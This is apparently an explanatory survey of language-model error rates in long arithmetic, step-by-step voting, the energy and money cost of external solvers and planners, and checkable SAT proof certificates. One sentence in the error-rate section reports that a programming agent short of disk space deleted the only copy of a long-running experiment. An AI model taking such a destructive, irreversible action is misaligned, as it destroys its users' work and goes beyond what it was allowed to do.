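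| Model | 300-digit sums (of 20) | 1,000-digit sums (of 20) | Other problems (of 180) | Total (of 220) | Failures without running out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 | 19 | 180 | 217 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 17 | 180 | 216 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 | 9 | 180 | 207 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 | 2 | 179 | 199 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 0 | 150 | 156 | 46 |

The first three models made all their errors on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Each model had one attempt per problem, so the gap of one problem between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 means little. The last column matters more for reliability, because a reply that runs out of tokens is not a silent error. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made all their errors in finished replies. The wrong sums had between 1 and 637 incorrect digits.

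GPT-6.1 Sol's 40 longest sums contained 26,000 columns of digits. If each of its three wrong answers came from one slip, it made about one slip per 8,700 columns, close to the rate of 0.0001 in the example above. That rate is very good by human standards, but it still makes long calculations unreliable.

#### How additions go wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier generation of models 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Every model without tools became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

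One kind of error is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For example, shifting the first number in 555,555 + 123,456 one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end, which may cause misalignment.

The other kind is a carry error in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. The model carries when they add up to 9, or fails to carry when they add up to 10. In 11 + 19, a model that misses the carry writes 20 instead of 30. These errors fit the compounding formula fairly well. On sums with 15 borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long, the number of correct carries before the first mistake was close to what a constant, independent error rate predicts.

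Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which let the model write and run short Python scripts. It did much better but still made errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result. An external calculator therefore doesn't make the whole system exact. Developers can remove both kinds of error by forcing the model to call the tool and having ordinary software insert the result, but only where they know in advance that a calculation is needed.

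The October 2026 results are better, with all three leading models solving every 100-digit sum. These models were newer and had more room to reason, so the two tests don't show how much each change helped.

#### Wrong products that look right

Small models still fail on much shorter problems. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five such models 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The models had to write the product directly, and their accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%.

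The wrong answers were often close to the right ones. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1% on average. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such pattern. In the two highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, as a carrying error would produce.

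A reader who checks only whether an answer is about the right size would miss most errors like these. GPT-5.2's answer to 127 × 82 is also off by about 1%.

### Taking a vote at every step

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding redundancy, and the same method can work for language models. Suppose a model answers a question three times and each attempt is right with probability p. If the attempts err independently, at least two are right, and so the majority is right, with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8% when p is 0.9, and from one in a thousand to about three in a million when p is 0.999.

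*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

The researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, for one move per call. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a winning strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Conventional software discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because they were more likely to contain mistakes. It counted each remaining reply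 as a vote and requested more until one answer led every other by three votes, then used the new position in the prompt for the next move. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

If a right answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and a lead of k = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives about a 99.9% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without error. Raising the lead by one vote makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of four instead of three for the same chance of success.

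In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total number of calls grows as s × ln(s), only slightly faster than the number of steps. Even so, the run needed at least 3.1 million model calls for a puzzle that a short program can solve. The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of moves each call has to produce, because two attempts are less likely to agree on a long sequence.

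Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to find out whether language models can carry out very long tasks. Their result is strong evidence that the models can. It also shows that a low error rate does not require a conventional program to compute the answers. But an error-free run of a million steps is still a sample. If the steps count as random trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three in a million for the error rate after voting. The much lower figure of one in a billion comes from the formula, which assumes that the votes are independent.

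### What voting needs

Voting works only when each step is small enough for the model to get it right more often than not. In the Tower of Hanoi, each call needs only the current position and the last move, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Many tasks don't split so neatly, or someone first has to work out how to split them. Meyerson and colleagues tried having models work out the steps for multiplication. With enough votes, their system solved all its problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, the latter well short of the reliability of the Tower of Hanoi run.

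The errors must also differ enough for the right answer to win. Before the full run, the researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. By the rule of three, this shows only that the model would fail twice on fewer than about 3 steps in 10,000. If its errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in a thousand, it would fail twice on one step in a million.

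In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially before the software discarded suspicious replies. One step took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies printed for that step, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where disk 2 was on top.

#### A shorter puzzle that defeated voting

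*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle where the same rule fails much sooner. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy and gave each move to a separate call. With a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11 (143 moves) but 16% with n = 12 (only 168 moves).

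The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Taking more votes makes errors on those moves more likely. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. Average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a handful of bad moves barely changes the average.

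To reduce these failures, Pushkin and Abbé asked the model to predict eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions whenever its votes disagreed, and then combined the predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 56% with n = 12, and the rate reached 76% even with n = 13. So the model could make the difficult moves, but it needed more context than the fully separated steps provided.

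#### Combining different models

The difficult moves in Checkers Jumping also varied from model to model, so a mixed panel might outvote the mistakes of any one member. The gain depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the standard formula, under which N votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes can count as more than 3.3.

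Panels of different models often have highly correlated errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

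These are mostly tests of judgement or knowledge, where one tempting wrong option can attract many votes. Voting should work better for exact computation. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that if wrong answers are spread over many values, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Arithmetic errors can coincide, though. Bie and colleagues found that several models, when they misalign numbers, are usually off by exactly one place, and two models that make the same shift will get the same wrong sum.

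Mathematics also has problems that every model gets wrong, and voting cannot recover a correct answer that no model gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found such problems in open-ended mathematics and programming, 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models suggested. Choosing more varied models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for variety gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but on one typical test the number fell only from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions.

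Voting can make a model very reliable on tasks like the Tower of Hanoi, but someone has to show that a new task is similar enough for voting to work. For multiplication or sorting, a conventional program that uses a proven algorithm makes this unnecessary.

### How low an error rate a task needs

The tolerable error rate per step is roughly the acceptable chance of failure divided by the number of steps. A million-step calculation that may fail 1% of the time needs an error rate of about one in 100 million per step. Proof checking, cryptography and chip verification often involve long chains of steps in which one error can invalidate the result.

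High volume has a similar effect even when each calculation is short. A payment company that performs a billion calculations a day would get a thousand wrong results at an error rate of one in a million. Even one known failure may be too many if customers can choose the inputs.

Many other uses tolerate much higher rates. Sato suggests that occasional errors in three-digit multiplication might be acceptable for everyday shopping, and that in critical work the appearance of such a multiplication could serve as a warning. An average error of 1.1% is harmless in a rough estimate of a building's heating costs but unacceptable in a bank balance. Rahman and colleagues found that in programming, agents often recover from mistakes because the computer's responses expose them. But this works only for reversible actions. In one run that counted as a success, an agent short of disk space deleted the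 only copy of a long-running experiment.

Error rates matter least where the answer itself is enough to check that it is correct, as with a completed Sudoku grid. A model with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt is then still usable. It needs two attempts on average, and its error rate affects only the amount of computation required.

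## Energy, time and money per answer

A processor core needs roughly ten billionths of a joule to add two numbers. In recent measurements, language models needed between 0.15 and 58 joules per token generated. The argument that external solvers save energy rests on this gap, but the gap overstates the saving because the model still has to read the question and phrase the reply. If it uses a solver, it also has to write the call and pass on the result. The solver saves energy only when it replaces more tokens than using it adds.

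### Where the energy goes

A model's weights are stored in memory beside the graphics processor (GPU). In a standard model, the GPU has to read nearly all of them for every token. If the model has 27 billion weights of two bytes each, the GPU reads about 54 billion bytes per token and does one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Moving the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a model of this size on a server with two Nvidia GPUs. When it answered one request at a time, it wrote about 48 tokens a second, so the GPUs read about 2.6 trillion bytes of weights a second.

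Chips also draw power when idle. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, distinguish this static power from the dynamic power used to do work. A GPU using only 60% of its arithmetic units still draws all of its static power.

Operators reduce both kinds of waste by batching, or running many requests through the model together. The GPU reads each weight once for the whole batch, and its arithmetic units spend less time idle.

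An ordinary processor core moves much less data. To add two numbers, it fetches one instruction, reads the numbers from storage next to the adder, and writes back the sum. A core that draws 10 watts and completes a billion instructions a second uses ten billionths of a joule per instruction. Modern cores draw less power than that and complete more instructions per second. The 96 cores in Luo and colleagues' server, for example, averaged about 3.5 watts each.

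### Current figures and what they count

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated the energy used per query from the servers' speed, power and running overhead. For models with more than 200 billion weights on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, the median was 0.31 watt-hours (about 1,100 joules), and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.16 to 0.60. Queries 15 times longer than usual needed 3.91 watt-hours, about 13 times that median.

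The researchers work at Microsoft, which runs such servers, and argue that prominent public estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because those estimates assume unrealistic operating conditions. In the version published in the journal *Joule*, Oviedo and colleagues add that total consumption would more than double if 10% of queries needed long reasoning. The medians are consistent with this, since 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 3.91 = 0.67 watt-hours per query, more than twice 0.31.

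Chung and colleagues measured energy use on real machines, but only for the GPUs. Luo and colleagues measured the whole server and found that 41–45% of the energy went to the CPUs, memory, fans and power supplies, which GPU readings don't include.

| Measurement | What it counts | Joules per token | Joules per answer or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo and colleagues, typical query | Servers and overhead (estimate) | – | 1,100 |
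| Oviedo and colleagues, long query | Servers and overhead (estimate) | – | 14,100 |
| Chung and colleagues, conversation, batches of 512 | GPU only | 0.15 | 95 |
| Chung and colleagues, science questions with reasoning, batches of 128 | GPU only | 0.31 | 2,192 |
| Luo and colleagues, conversation on a busy server | Whole server | 0.92 | – |
| Luo and colleagues, competition mathematics with reasoning, one request at a time | Whole server | 29.8 | 313,200 |
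| Luo and colleagues, programming agent, one task at a time | Whole server | 58.4 | 2,989,000 |

Energy per token varies mostly with how many users the server is handling at once. Luo and colleagues' server drew about 1,400 watts whether it was generating 48 tokens a second for one user or 1,494 for many, so each token for the single user used about 32 times as much energy.

Long answers make batching harder. The GPU has to keep data about every earlier token of every request, and when its memory is full it can't take on more requests. This is why, in Chung and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning problems. The reasoning answers were also 11 times as long, and the two effects together raised the energy per answer 23-fold. Adding hardware can save energy. With a second H100, the batch size for another model rose from 64 requests to 2,048,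 and its lowest energy per token fell by 68%.

Agents use more time and energy for other reasons too. Their context grows with every turn, so each turn takes longer, and the GPUs sit idle while tools run. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the two GPUs still drew about 150 watts during tool calls.

An advocate of solvers can therefore inflate the apparent saving by a factor of 30 by using the single-user figure. The calculations below use 0.92 joules per token, which is favourable to the model, although the largest commercial models may need more.

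### A sum of two 1,000-digit numbers

Suppose a user types in two 1,000-digit numbers and asks for the sum, and the model always gets it right. The comparison also needs some less certain assumptions:

- A token holds three digits, so each number takes 334 tokens.
- A model that works through the columns in writing uses ten tokens per column.
- A conventional program uses ten instructions per column.
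- A tool call takes 30 tokens, plus any numbers the model has to copy into it.
- Reading costs nothing. In reality it costs something, but less per token than writing, because the GPU can process many input tokens together.

The program runs 10,000 instructions in ten microseconds, using 0.0001 joules. The model uses 10,000 tokens and 9,200 joules to work through the columns, about 92 million times as much energy. But the program can't read the user's message or write the reply, so a fair comparison should include the model's tokens in both cases.

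| How the system gets the sum | Tokens written | Joules |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the answer directly | 334 | 307 |
| The model works through the columns, then writes the answer | 10,334 | 9,507 |
| The model copies both numbers into a call, then copies out the result | 1,032 | 949 |
| The call refers to stored numbers, and software inserts the result | 30 | 28 |

Running the program uses too little energy to affect any row of the table. Even starting a Python interpreter, which might keep a 10-watt core busy for a twentieth of a second, adds only half a joule.

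With these numbers, the call uses a tenth as much energy as written column work but three times as much as a direct answer. Most of the call's tokens go to copying. An ordinary call, which includes this copying, saves energy if the model would otherwise write more than about 0.7 tokens of working per column.

Current models probably write much more than that. In Mohsenvand's comparison of models without tools, Gemini 4 Argon ran through its 32,768 tokens on eight of the twenty 1,000-digit sums without producing an answer. At 0.92 joules per token, each of those attempts would have used about 30,000 joules.

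### When a call pays for itself

The same calculation works for any solver. A call saves energy if

tokens avoided > tokens added + S / e

where S is the energy the solver uses and e is the energy per token. The added tokens are those the model writes for the call and for handling the result. On a 10-watt core, one second of solving costs as much as 11 tokens.

Doing short sums inside the network, with circuits like Sah's, costs less than calling an external solver if the network can do them reliably. The answer to 482 + 917 takes two tokens, while a call takes about 30.

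The extra weights add cost, though, because the model may run them on every token, including those with no arithmetic. If they made each token 10% more expensive, a 300-token reply would cost as much as 330 ordinary tokens, which would cancel the saving from avoiding one call. The overhead can be much smaller. Mohsenvand's arithmetic adapter adds only 1.2% to the weights used in each pass.

*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* reports measurements that favor using a solver and others that don't, all from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a laptop. In one set of puzzles, the model had to order several items from statements such as "A comes before B". When it translated each puzzle for a solver in one call, it got 98.3% right, using an average of 550 tokens and 8.3 seconds. Taking a vote among five answers produced without the solver used 839 tokens and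 11.6 seconds, and got 70.0% right.

On puzzles with rules about whole groups, such as "all data tasks come before all model tasks", the solver route was less accurate than the model answering directly (81.7% versus 85.0%). It also took 16.1 seconds, longer than even the five-answer vote.

A third set, from a public benchmark, is harder to classify because the solver route used more tokens per attempt but slightly fewer per correct answer. It used 703 tokens, against 259 for a direct answer, but raised accuracy from 31.7% to 93.3%, which works out to about 750 tokens per correct answer against 820. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* reports no energy measurements, but it does report times. The solver took about 3 milliseconds of an 11-second process, and the model took almost all the rest to write the translation.

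#### Money

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so the same rule works with prices instead of joules. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, the column-by-column sum would cost about 10 cents, the call with copied numbers 1 cent, and the call with stored numbers 0.03 cents.

Electricity is a very small part of the price. The 9,507 joules for the column work are 2.6 watt-hours, which cost less than 0.03 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The customer mostly pays for hardware, staff, development and profit, so a solver can save a lot of money while saving very little electricity. For important answers, both savings may matter less than the cost of an error, such as the penalty for a wrong tax return.

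### Planning

External solvers used to beat language models easily at planning. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on 600 small block-stacking tasks. The model solved 97.8% of them, taking an average of 40 seconds. The planner Fast Downward solved all of them in 0.12 seconds each. On a version that disguised the names of the objects and actions, o1-preview solved only 52.8% and took 83 seconds, while Fast Downward's results stayed the same.

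The accuracy gap has since closed. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three planners tested, solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, Gemini still solved 231.

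The totals hide large differences between domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 lift-control tasks, against Gemini's 36, and 31 tasks with exploration rovers, against Gemini's 16.

The planners had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task, and typically needed only seconds. Corrêa and colleagues write that the language models used "orders of magnitude more energy" than the planners, but they didn't measure the energy use of either.

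By a rough estimate, symbolic planners use much less energy than Gemini on easy tasks. Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, which would use about 60,000 joules at 0.92 joules per token. A planner that finishes in five seconds on a 10-watt core uses 50 joules, about a thousandth of that, but one that runs for the full half-hour uses 18,000 joules, nearly a third. Google doesn't publish Gemini's energy use per token, so the true ratios could be quite different, but the planner's advantage shrinks as its search gets longer.

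This suggests running the planner for a few seconds first and using the model only if that fails. Another option is to have the model write a program for the whole domain. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. That strategy fits in a short program, which could solve the next thousand tasks without reasoning tokens. But the strategy doesn't give the shortest plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

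### What it costs to compute inside a network

Small networks built for exact computation avoid the expense of a large chat model, but they still do far more work than a conventional program. Mohsenvand's model runs in a web browser on an Apple M4 laptop. In a test of 50 divisions of small numbers to ten decimal places, it took a median of 7.0 seconds per division. Each division typically needed 65 passes through the network, at about a tenth of a second per pass. At that rate, a 1,000-digit sum would take about 100 seconds. A conventional program on the same laptop could do either calculation in well under a millisecond.

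When a server ran the comparison's 220 problems together, the model needed only 1,001 passes, because the software could put views from different problems into the same batch. This makes better use of the GPU but doesn't reduce the number of single-digit steps, which came to 64,700.

Percepta's interpreter is much smaller. If attention in each of its seven layers uses the standard four 36 × 36 weight matrices, those matrices alone require 7 × 4 × 36 × 36 ≈ 36,000 multiplications per token. An instruction that takes five tokens therefore requires about 180,000 multiplications, while a processor does the same work in one or a few instructions. Better engineering can reduce that number, for example by skipping zero weights. But a network that imitates a processor will probably always need more computation than the processor, because the network's arithmetic has to run on a chip that could have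 executed the instruction directly.

### A robot that plans

The most widely reported energy saving comes from a robot experiment at Tufts University. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to make a simulated robot arm solve the Tower of Hanoi with three blocks. One was π0, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The other combined a conventional planner with small networks that recognise the blocks and move the arm.

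The system with the planner solved the puzzle in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for π0. With four blocks, which neither had seen in training, it succeeded in 78% of attempts and π0 in none. Training the planner system took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules, while adapting π0 took 40 hours and 68.5 megajoules. Tufts' *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* gives the ratio of training energy as 1%, which is about right, though neither figure includes π0's original training.

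Reposted versions of the university's announcement also say that the planner system needs only 5% of the energy to run. The paper's measurements give about 10%, or 0.83 kilojoules per attempt with three blocks against 7.96. The paper counts no GPU power for the planner system, which is fair for a robot without a GPU. An idle GPU drawing the 25 watts the researchers measured would raise the planner system's energy use to about 1.9 kilojoules per attempt, or 24%.

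The experiment provides less evidence about planners than these ratios suggest. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan one step at a time, but it failed every attempt and used almost as much energy as π0 alone. Most of the failures they saw in π0 were in physical movements, such as repeatedly missing a block, so better planning wouldn't have prevented them. Much of the energy saving must therefore come from the small control networks, which ran without a GPU.

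The Tower of Hanoi also suits a planner unusually well, because a few exact rules describe the whole task. A test on one simulated puzzle with one large model can't show whether a planner would help with folding laundry, which has no such rules, or how much it would save.

### When a solver adds cost or gets stuck

A solver can make a system slower even when the solver has very little work to do. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a very simple form of the game Sokoban, in which the player only pushes one box along a straight corridor. They then gave GPT-5-mini access to a planner, with a limit of 60 seconds per run and up to three attempts at each puzzle.

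Monti and colleagues found the version with the planner "considerably slower" than the model alone. Collecting one set of results took an average of 75 minutes, and the version was so expensive that they halved the number of repetitions. Accuracy improved only modestly, mostly because the model miscounted the length of the corridor and sent the planner the wrong puzzle. They don't separate the planner's time from the model's, so the delay may come mainly from the repeated calls. The planner also had no real search to do, because every solution was the same push repeated.

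*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from other tasks. A solver helped only when a problem stated nearly all the information needed and had many possibilities to search. GPT-4o did better without a solver on logic questions that needed just a few steps. Trial and error helps on hard Zebra puzzles, which involve matching people, houses and pets from a list of clues. Given one worked example, the small and older model CodeLlama-13B could beat GPT-4o on these puzzles by passing them to a solver. These models are now out of date, and newer ones can do more searching on their own, which changes which problems a solver helps with. But the distinction between short deductions and large searches fits the break-even rule, because search uses up reasoning tokens.

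The solver can also fail on the searches that would save the most tokens. Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 planning tasks unsolved. Those attempts would have taken 63 hours if each had run for the full 30 minutes, but some may have run out of memory sooner.

The size of a problem is a poor guide to how long it will take to solve. SAT solvers often handle formulas with millions of variables but can fail on one with a few hundred. A famous example is a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. Simple counting shows that this is impossible, but standard SAT solvers instead rule out combinations by a form of reasoning called resolution. The mathematician Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any resolution proof for these formulas must grow exponentially with n. A solver with rules for counting can settle the question quickly, and so can a language model that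 recognises the puzzle.

Since nobody can reliably predict which problems will be this hard, callers usually set a time limit. The right limit depends on whether the GPUs can do other work while the solver runs. On a shared server they can serve other users, so a failed ten-second attempt on a 10-watt core uses about 100 joules, as much energy as 110 tokens. If two GPUs like those in Luo and colleagues' server have to sit idle for those ten seconds, they use another 1,500 joules, which brings the total to the energy of 1,700 tokens.

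## Certificates: answers that can be checked without trusting the solver

In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that programs for complex tasks should supply a certificate with every answer. Such a program, called a certifying algorithm, takes an input x and returns an answer y with a certificate w. A checker accepts the answer only if w proves that y is correct for x. The user must also be able to understand why w proves this.

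Their first example is a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The problem is to decide whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. The certificate is the colouring if one exists, and otherwise a loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. To check the loop, the checker only has to confirm that it is in the graph and count its lines. The user doesn't need to know that every graph that can't be coloured this way contains such a loop, which is harder to prove.

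Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a mistake in LEDA, their library of graph programs. One program tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, together with a drawing that had no crossings. The code had implemented a correct published algorithm incorrectly. The later version backs each "non-planar" answer by identifying one of two small patterns that no planar graph contains. The first certifying version was much slower on large graphs, and finding one as fast as the original program took some time.

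### Solutions, impossibility and optimality

Many solutions are their own certificates. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051. VAL, a common checker for plans, goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one's conditions hold, applies its effects, and compares the final situation with the goal. In the earlier blocks example, VAL would reject a plan that starts by lifting block B, because block A is on top of it.

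It is usually harder to show that no solution exists. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, studied whether the numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple such as 3, 4 and 5, where a² + b² = c². This is possible for n = 7,824, and a computer can check the two groups in a second. It is impossible for n = 7,825, but there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to assign the numbers to groups, far too many to try one by one.

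Checking that a solution is the best possible is harder than checking that it is valid. The solver returned a 1564 km tour of Austria's provincial capitals and labelled it "optimal". Adding up the distances confirms the length, but not that every other tour is at least as long. Similarly, VAL can confirm that a four-step plan works, but proving it the shortest means ruling out every plan of three steps or fewer. A planner can encode whether such a plan exists as a SAT formula and use a SAT solver to produce a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

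Some optimal answers have short certificates. Suppose one-way roads lead from S to A (2 km), from S to B (5 km) and from A to B (1 km), and a program gives the shortest distances from S as 2 km to A and 3 km to B. McConnell and colleagues describe a two-part check. First, for every road, the distance listed for its end must not exceed the distance listed for its start plus the road's length. The roads into B pass because 3 ≤ 0 + 5 and 3 ≤ 2 + 1. If every road passes, no route is shorter than the list says. Second, each place except S needs a road into it for which these two amounts are equal, which shows that a route of the listed length exists. For B this is the road from A.

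Finding the shortest plan is the same problem on a map where each place is a possible situation. With dozens of blocks, there are far too many situations to list, so this certificate is no longer practical.

### A refutation in full

Proofs of impossibility from SAT solvers work with clauses, which are conditions joined by "or". Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two variables and four clauses:

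1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so no assignment satisfies them all. Listing every assignment would take too long with a hundred variables, so a solver writes a series of new clauses that each follow from earlier ones. It finishes with the empty clause, which contains no literals and so can never be true.

For each new clause, the solver also supplies hints, which are the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it. The checker assumes the new clause is false and goes through the hints in order. Each hinted clause before the last must have only one way left to be true, which fixes the value of another variable, and the last must be false under the values fixed so far.

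| New clause | Hints | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| 5: x | 1, 2 | Assumes x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true. Clause 2 needs x true or y false, and neither holds. The assumption was wrong, so the checker adds "x" as clause 5. |
| 6: empty | 5, 3, 4 | Has nothing to assume. Clause 5 requires x to be true. Clause 3 then requires y to be true. Clause 4 needs one of them to be false, and neither is. The checker accepts the refutation. |

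In the file that the solver writes, x is 1, y is 2, a minus sign means "not", and 0 ends a list. The whole certificate is two lines:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only x, with hints 1 and 2. The second adds clause 6, which is empty, with hints 5, 3 and 4.

Any assignment that satisfied the original clauses would also satisfy every clause that follows from them, including the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. This argument doesn't depend on how the solver found the two lines, and a faulty solver's hints can't make the checker accept an invalid proof. If clause 4 were missing, setting both variables to true would satisfy the remaining clauses. On the last line, the checker would then derive x true and y true without finding a clause that fails, and no other hints would change that.

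### DRAT, LRAT and verified checkers

The two lines above are in the LRAT format. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so proofs are easy for solvers to write but slow to check. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) explains that a checker without hints may have to work out thousands of forced values to confirm a single new clause, and that most of the effort goes into finding the clauses that force them. The paper introduced LRAT to remove this search.

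In the original LRAT process, the solver writes a DRAT proof, an ordinary program checks it and adds hints to produce an LRAT proof, and a verified checker checks the result. Only the verified checker has to be correct. The ordinary program could even turn a faulty proof into a valid one, and the valid proof would still establish the answer. Some solvers now write LRAT proofs directly, and according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking such a proof can take less time than solving the problem.

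Both formats also let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory, and add some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones. Such a clause may rule out some solutions but never all of them. In the Pythagorean problem, the two groups are interchangeable, so Heule and colleagues put the number 2,520 in the first group from the start. Swapping the groups turns any solution with 2,520 in the second group into one with it in the first.

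LRAT checkers are simple enough to prove correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built one in Coq and another in ACL2, both proof assistants. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write a newer checker and prove that it accepts a file only if the formula in it is unsatisfiable. On large proofs, this checker is as fast as lrat-trim, an unverified checker, when both use one thread, and it takes 38% of lrat-trim's time when it uses eight. It rejected about 3,200 invalid certificates in one set of tests. The guarantee still depends on the compiler, the code that prints the verdict, and a correct statement of what the checker should do.

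### How large certificates become

The proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem was almost 200 terabytes in DRAT format. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. They published a compressed file of 68 gigabytes from which others could reconstruct the proof.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second run, using a checker that had been proved correct. Solving the cases again took 508 days of processor time, adding hints to the proof took 871, and the verified check took 2,608. The proof filled 175 terabytes without hints and 389 with them. Checking took about five times as much processor time as solving, but it did not require trusting the solver.

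Newer tools avoid storing such files. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) describes a system that feeds a certificate into the proof assistant Lean while the solver is still writing it. One test was the empty-hexagon theorem: among any 30 points in the plane, with no three in a line, some six form a convex hexagon with none of the others inside. The system checked 174 terabytes of certificates for this theorem without saving any to disk. Memory use depends on how many clauses are in use at a time, and stayed below 4 gigabytes for a single certificate of about 500 gigabytes.

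The drawback is that a later auditor has no file to inspect and must run the solver again. Stored files can disappear too. Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the 68-gigabyte Pythagorean file no longer worked. Lean has to run its checker as compiled code to handle this much data, so the resulting theorem depends on the compiler as well as the kernel.

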